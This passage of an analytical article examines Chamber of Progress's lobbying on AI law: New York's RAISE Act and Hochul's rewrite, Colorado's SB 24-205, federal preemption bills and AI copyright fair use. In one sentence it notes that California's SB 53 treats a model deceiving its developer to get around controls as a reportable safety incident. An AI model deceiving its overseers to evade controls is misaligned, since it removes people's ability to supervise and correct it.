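| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations |

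Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the coverage rule. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* describes the plan, the release ban and the penalties. The words "reasonable" and "unreasonable" let the state attorney general challenge a company's judgment about safety as well as its paperwork. Chamber of Progress's older arguments about open-ended duties therefore had more force against the RAISE Act than against SB 53.

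Chamber of Progress was the first of nine signers of a May 12 letter to New York's legislative leaders opposing the RAISE Act, which passed a month later. The R Street Institute, a think tank that also signed, posted the letter as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

The coalition objected first to yearly independent audits and to the possibility that companies would need official approval before releasing or updating a model. Neither provision seems to have been in the bill by June, if either ever was. In a letter to Governor Kathy Hochul supporting the passed bill, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), New York parents listed safety plans, testing, incident reports and the release ban. They mentioned neither audits nor approval, and said the bill created no new bureaucracy. As Transformer described the ban, whether a company could release a model would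 depend on the company's own tests.

The coalition said that developers would have to answer for harm by third parties, including harm done with apps that others had built on their models. It compared this to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road. The version that the New York State Senate first considered covered harm that a model had "materially enabled," so other people's misuse could count, but only if the harm killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in damage. The passed bill required developers to take reasonable precautions against harm on that scale. The top fine of $30 million would have been 3 percent of a $1 billion loss, far less than making the developer pay for the damage. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, used a different car comparison, to seat belts and airbags. It fits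 the bill better, since carmakers have to install those without being to blame for every crash.

The coalition also objected that the bill punished investment in research by tying fines to a company's headcount and spending on computing. The bill that passed set fixed maximum fines instead, which addressed the complaint. It is unclear whether this helped the "upstart model developers" the coalition wanted to protect, because a fine that grows with spending is lighter for a small company, while a $10 million fine hurts a startup far more than Google.

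The coalition also objected that the bill exempted EmpireAI, a state project that gives New York universities computing power for AI research. It asked why the project was exempt if these models were so dangerous, and concluded that the exemption amounted to an admission that the rules were unnecessary. The question is a good one, because a dangerous model is no safer when a university trains it. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because an unjustified exemption is a reason to remove the exemption, which the coalition didn't request.

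Its last major point was that New York would become "a de facto national regulator." This is partly right, because developers generally release the same model across the country, so a strict rule in one large state can affect what everyone gets. But states routinely set rules for out-of-state companies that sell to their residents. A release ban in New York might delay a model everywhere. Disclosure is a much smaller problem because a company can publish one safety plan for all fifty states.

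### The veto request and Hochul's rewrite

After the bill passed, Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto it. According to Transformer, the group told her that the bill lacked "a clear policy rationale" and "a concrete benefit to public welfare," and that nobody had shown an urgent need to act on this scale.

Bores told the publication that AI companies had not kept their 2023 promises to the White House, because they had failed to do the right checks and had released models without public safety documents. He saw this as a potential market failure. He argued that companies that need to raise money or hit quarterly targets have a strong incentive to take shortcuts, so the government should set a minimum standard for all of them. Anthropic had made much the same argument for SB 53.

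This answers the charge that the bill had no purpose, but supporters had a harder time showing a benefit. They couldn't point to a catastrophe that disclosure had prevented, though no one could reasonably expect them to before such a law existed. A legislature that required that kind of proof could never act ahead of a new danger.

The RAISE Act's spending threshold addressed most of the concern about startups, though less fully than SB 53's revenue threshold. Transformer noted that the act would probably cover Safe Superintelligence, a company with no revenue that is thought to train very large models. So the bill could have applied to a startup, but only one with more than $100 million to spend on computing.

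New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after the Legislature has passed it. In December 2025, Hochul crossed out the RAISE Act and substituted text that closely followed SB 53, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. One of them said she had removed the release ban and the requirement for detailed safety standards that reasonably reduce risk. The later amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, supports their account that she copied from SB 53. It repeals the passed version and repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from SB 53 about developers "taking due care."

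Hochul signed the act on December 19. The amendments cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *S6953B / A6453B* on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site.

Chamber of Progress didn't get its veto, but the state dropped the parts of the bill that the group's arguments applied to best. Julie Samuels, one of the group's directors, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy." Patchwork is the industry's word for differing state laws that a company must obey at the same time. Samuels was speaking as head of the association Tech:NYC (2025), not for Chamber of Progress, but her statement shows that at least one person close to the group could accept a disclosure law.

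### Colorado and the rule about uses

Colorado's SB 24-205 is a useful test of the group's principle because it covers discrimination by AI systems that affect consumers, which concerns how people use AI. Chamber of Progress opposed it too. In Chamber of Progress' *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205*, Kouri Marshall, its director for the central region, told a state task force that legislators had regulated technology when they should have policed harm. The letter is dated December 17, 2025, but a copy was online before then, so the year is probably a mistake for 2024. Marshall argued that existing civil rights law already covered decisions by algorithms, that consumers deserved equal protection online and offline, and that the state should close any gaps one sector at a time. He also asked for a delay. The group's position is consistent if its rule is to punish a harmful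 result whatever tool caused it, but that rule is narrower than "regulate uses, not development" suggests and allows very little new law about AI.

### The laws in force

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must also advise the Legislature each year on whether to change how the law defines the models and companies it covers.

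The incident reports will give both sides less evidence than they might like, because they will combine cases and leave out the companies' names. The September amendments also narrowed what developers have to report. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Transformer observed that, with the audits gone, the state would depend almost entirely on insiders to learn that a company was breaking its own safety rules. The final law's whistleblower protections don't cover outside contractors. A low incident count in January would therefore be weak evidence that the risks were imaginary.

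## What the group asks of Washington: preemption of state laws and fair use for AI training

In 2025, several large AI companies asked for a federal law to override state rules like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the Trump administration has since taken up the cause. Chamber of Progress has separately asked the administration to help AI developers in copyright lawsuits.

### What the group has said about preemption

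It is hard to find any statement by Kovacevich or Chamber of Progress on the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025, President Trump's executive order of that December, or the federal bills of 2026, though they may well have made some. The closest is the May 2025 coalition letter against the RAISE Act, whose signers complained that New York would become a national regulator. People often give that as a reason for preemption, but the signers asked Albany to drop the bill and did not ask Congress to act.

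GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* lists the "Chamber of Commerce", a different organization from Chamber of Progress, among the moratorium's supporters.

The partners' views don't settle the matter either. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a history of the moratorium, compares what companies told the administration in early 2025. Google wanted preemption along with a national framework for frontier models, while a16z wanted a federal law overriding state restrictions on model development. Amazon complained of a patchwork but did not ask for preemption. The Financial Times later reported that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for the moratorium. A group that depends on these companies' dues probably favors some form of preemption, but that is a guess, and it doesn't show which form.

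### The argument for one national rule

Developers sell the same models in every state, so the group argues that if states write different rules, a developer has to follow all of them, which costs money and can delay products. It adds that the strictest large state ends up deciding for people who have no vote there, as the coalition warned about New York. The group therefore wants Congress, which represents the whole country, to set the rule.

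People who want AI safeguards accept part of the case for preemption. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) granted that preemption would in principle make rules more consistent and compliance simpler. Transformer reported during the RAISE Act fight that almost everyone agreed a federal standard would be better.

The claim about costs has the weakest support. The trade group CCIA estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The figure is mostly a forecast of adoption and doesn't measure what developers spend to follow many sets of rules. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became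 law. PBS noted that many state AI laws deal with matters like election deepfakes or the government's own use of AI, which hardly affect a company training a frontier model.

Obsolete's reporter asked the moratorium's supporters for examples of state laws that conflict. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that state legislation contained 57 different definitions of AI, but he gave no example of two laws a company could not obey at once. Two state laws appeared to conflict because Colorado requires companies to keep hiring data to prove they don't discriminate, while California lets people have their data deleted. But California's law has an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep. The 57 definitions still create a lot of work for lawyers, but the Institute for Family Studies (2026) concluded from its own review that state AI law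 was not the "dire" patchwork the administration described.

The complaint about fifty rules is also in some tension with the complaint about one dominant state, because companies that follow the strictest state everywhere have one rule in practice. A piece in Fortune (2026) similarly argued that the leading states' laws increasingly work as national standards. California's and New York's frontier laws have also been nearly identical since Hochul's rewrite. The remaining objection, that Californians are writing rules for Ohioans, is serious and would stand even if compliance cost nothing. But it is a reason for Congress to write a rule, and the 2025 moratorium contained none.

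### Preemption with nothing in its place

The policy analyst Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" for the R Street Institute in May 2024. A year later, R Street signed the letter against the RAISE Act with Chamber of Progress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. Congress had replaced state rules with national ones before, for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994, but it had almost never overridden state laws without putting anything in their place, according to Obsolete. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had said "We can't preempt something with nothing" in February 2025, before he became one of the ban's main supporters.

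Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but warned that the ban would leave "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop." Nicole Alvarez of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the same objection when House Republicans revived the idea that November. The objection is hard to answer if the case for preemption is that Congress should decide because it represents everyone, since that argument gives no obvious reason to block state laws when Congress decides nothing.

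Late changes to the ban also reduced the legal certainty it would have given companies. Negotiators cut it to five years and tried to exempt laws on child safety and on people's names and likenesses. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, found that the wording seemed to miss some of the laws its drafters meant to protect. A new test of "undue or disproportionate burden" would also have led to years of litigation over which state laws still applied to companies.

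The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on July 1, 2025. The outcome was less certain than the margin suggests. A few days earlier, opponents were still working out whether they could find four Republicans to join them. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee at first supported the ban but turned against it over protections for children and creators.

Trump then tried to achieve some of the same effect without Congress. In an order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut states with "onerous" laws off from some federal broadband money. The order promised to spare certain laws, including child safety protections, but the Center for American Progress said in *President Trump’s AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat* that it did not keep that promise. Lawsuits are also a slow way to remove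 state laws because, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out, each one deals with a single law, which the challenger has to prove unconstitutional.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act instead. The White House framework proposed that states should not regulate AI development or penalize developers for other people's unlawful conduct with their models, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. O'Boyle's two main objections to SB 1047 were that it would do these things. The resemblance doesn't show that the group influenced the framework, since much of the industry had been making the same case.

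### Preemption with a federal standard

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, spent 2026 working on bills that would put something in place of the state laws.

| Proposal | Federal rules | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Ten-year ban on AI regulation, cut to five years in late negotiations |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, draft of June 2026 | A federal AI framework | Three-year bar on laws "specifically regulating the development" of models; general laws and common-law claims survive |
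| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules for developers training models above 10^26 operations | No "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting |
| FRONTIER Act, changes outlined in November 2026 | Full text not yet published | States may keep laws that protect people more than the federal one |

eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* describes the June draft's terms, and Broadband Breakfast those of the FRONTIER Act. The June draft would probably have suspended much of SB 53. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill dealt with the same subjects as SB 53, though the word "new" might have spared laws already in force.

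Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, told Transformer that the best version of his bill would be a federal one, but "the optimal version is one that exists." That argument justifies state laws while Congress does nothing, but gives little reason to keep them once a good federal law is in force. Scott Wiener recalled that opponents of California's 2018 privacy law had also warned of a patchwork, and that six years later Congress still had not passed a national privacy law. He added that companies that tell states to wait for Congress are often the ones blocking bills there. It is impossible to say whether that is true of Chamber of Progress on AI without knowing which federal rules it would accept. Its view that government should leave development alone would seem to count against a strict federal law as much as a strict state one.

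Trahan's November revision would set minimum federal rules. People in states without AI laws would gain some protection, and California and New York could keep their own laws. A company that objects to differing state rules would gain much less, because any state could still add to the federal ones.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so Obernolte and Trahan would have to introduce theirs again. Transformer's analysis of the results, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before, though Trump would still have to sign it. Preempting state laws without federal rules to replace them looks out of reach for now. Chamber of Progress, which has spent five years cultivating Democrats, will presumably have to say which federal rules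 it would accept in exchange for preemption.

### The fair use campaign

The group has been publicly active on copyright. Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and AI companies rely on it to defend training models on books, articles, music and images they haven't licensed. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

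The group sent its views to the US Copyright Office in 2023, as it announced in Chamber of Progress' *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO* (2023). It launched a public campaign, Generate and Create, on June 6, 2024, according to a Hollywood Reporter story reposted by Currier (2024) in *Big Tech Launches Campaign to Defend AI Use*. Chamber of Progress says the campaign promotes artists who work with AI and supports fair use protections for "AI training and output." A rule of regulating uses and leaving development alone would explain defending training, but not output, which people get by using a model.

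That October, more than 10,500 creative professionals signed a statement against unlicensed training on their work. Adam Eisgrau, who ran the group's copyright policy, replied in Chamber of Progress' *Undermining Fair Use Would Hinder Creativity and Competition* (2024) that a licensing regime would "seriously compromise creativity, competition, and existing bedrock copyright law." He has a point about competition, because Google can afford to license a library and a new company often can't. But several of the group's partners are defendants in copyright suits and would save a lot of money if his view prevailed.

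NetChoice, another trade association, co-led the group's 2024 brief for Anthropic. Dayen says in one place that the case was about song lyrics and in another that Anthropic lost it. This is puzzling because the suit that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle was about books.

### The October 2025 letter and the $1.5 trillion

In October 2025 Chamber of Progress wrote to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, in response to a government request for comments on AI. It wanted Trump to order the Justice and Commerce departments to back AI developers in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025), the departments would oppose certifying large classes of plaintiffs and argue against "heavily compounded" damages. The group also wanted the White House to draft legislation limiting damages, which Congress could take up in 2026.

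The letter put AI companies' possible liability at up to $1.5 trillion and called this an "existential risk." Copyright owners can often claim statutory damages, which are sums fixed by law, without proving what they lost. The maximum of $150,000 per work applies only to willful infringement. The $1.5 trillion figure matches a worst case in which courts award that maximum for each of ten million works, though the group may have reached it another way. At the ordinary minimum of $750 per work, damages for the same ten million works would total $7.5 billion.

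Anthropic faced possible damages of more than $1 trillion for downloading millions of pirated books, but it settled for $1.5 billion, less than 0.15 percent of that amount.

A different law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, penalizes getting around technical protections. Complete Music Update's *After Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement, big tech takes aim at statutory damages* (2025) quotes the group's explanation that statutory damages under the act run from $200 to $2,500 "per act of circumvention, not per work." A company that scraped the same song from YouTube five times could owe damages five times. Record labels have made this claim against two AI music companies, Udio and Suno, the latter of which is one of the group's partners.

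The group argued that Congress designed statutory damages half a century ago for people who infringe a few works at a time. It said these damages, combined with class actions, force AI companies to settle early, so courts never clarify whether training is fair use. The argument has some merit because a company that thinks it will probably win may still settle if losing would bankrupt it, and a case that settles never reaches an appeals court.

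Anthropic is an awkward example, though, because Judge William Alsup had already ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The company's legal risk came from where it got the other books. Cory Doctorow, a writer who worked for many years with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, told Dayen that the lawsuits rest on two theories. One is that copying works temporarily to analyze them, and publishing the analysis, is infringement, which he thinks is wrong. The other is that pirating e-books is infringement, which he called "obviously right." He accused the group of conflating the two.

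That criticism is strongest against the request to limit damages. If training is fair use, a developer owes nothing for it, so a limit helps developers that lose in court, and so far they have been most likely to lose on piracy claims. Congress could reasonably decide that $150,000 is too much for one pirated e-book, but that would be a reason to lower penalties for everyone, not just AI developers.

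Chris Pedigo of Digital Content Next, a publishers' association, objected on broader grounds. In *Chamber of Progress asks for blank check for big tech* (Pedigo, 2025), he argued that judges must assess fair use case by case, and that a blanket rule would destroy the market for licensing articles to AI companies. He overstated the request, since government lawyers can argue for fair use but judges would still decide. His point about licensing is stronger. News publishers sell much the same thing that a chatbot gives away when it summarizes the news, and their existing deals show that some AI companies are willing to pay for it.

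### What the courts have decided

A day after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but only because the authors had not shown that its models hurt their sales. He rejected Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, and warned that AI could flood the market with substitutes for human work. Pedigo read both decisions as findings that the companies had probably built their models unlawfully, though that is a strained reading of the Meta decision, since Meta won.

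A court gave Anthropic's settlement final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). On September 29 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defense for training a legal search tool on case summaries from its rival Westlaw. The judges distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains unsettled. The ruling weakens the fair use defense for anyone who trains a product to compete directly with the works it learned from, but it is less relevant to general chatbots.

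Chamber of Progress had by then turned to Chhabria's worry about flooded markets. In August 2026 it filed a joint brief with EFF in another AI copyright case. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) argues that copyright exists to prevent infringement, not creative competition, and that judges should not let "speculative competitive harms" tip the balance. EFF's participation is decent evidence that the fair use argument has support outside the industry. O'Boyle had also called the harms in SB 1047 speculative, but a copyright trial can test claims of harm. Authors can present sales figures, and in Meta's case they lost for lack of evidence.

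### How the two requests fit together

The White House framework of March 2026 addressed both preemption and copyright. It would shield developers from lawsuits and would not require them to license training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). However, Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the administration told Congress to let the courts decide whether training infringes copyright.

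Preemption and a broad reading of fair use both appeal to developers because they leave fewer people able to sue or fine them, but the arguments for them are quite different. Copyright is already federal law, so a developer faces the same Copyright Act in Texas as in New York, and the Supreme Court can settle disagreements among appeals courts about what it means. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws therefore doesn't support the October letter. Chamber of Progress wants the existing national rule on copying to cost developers less.
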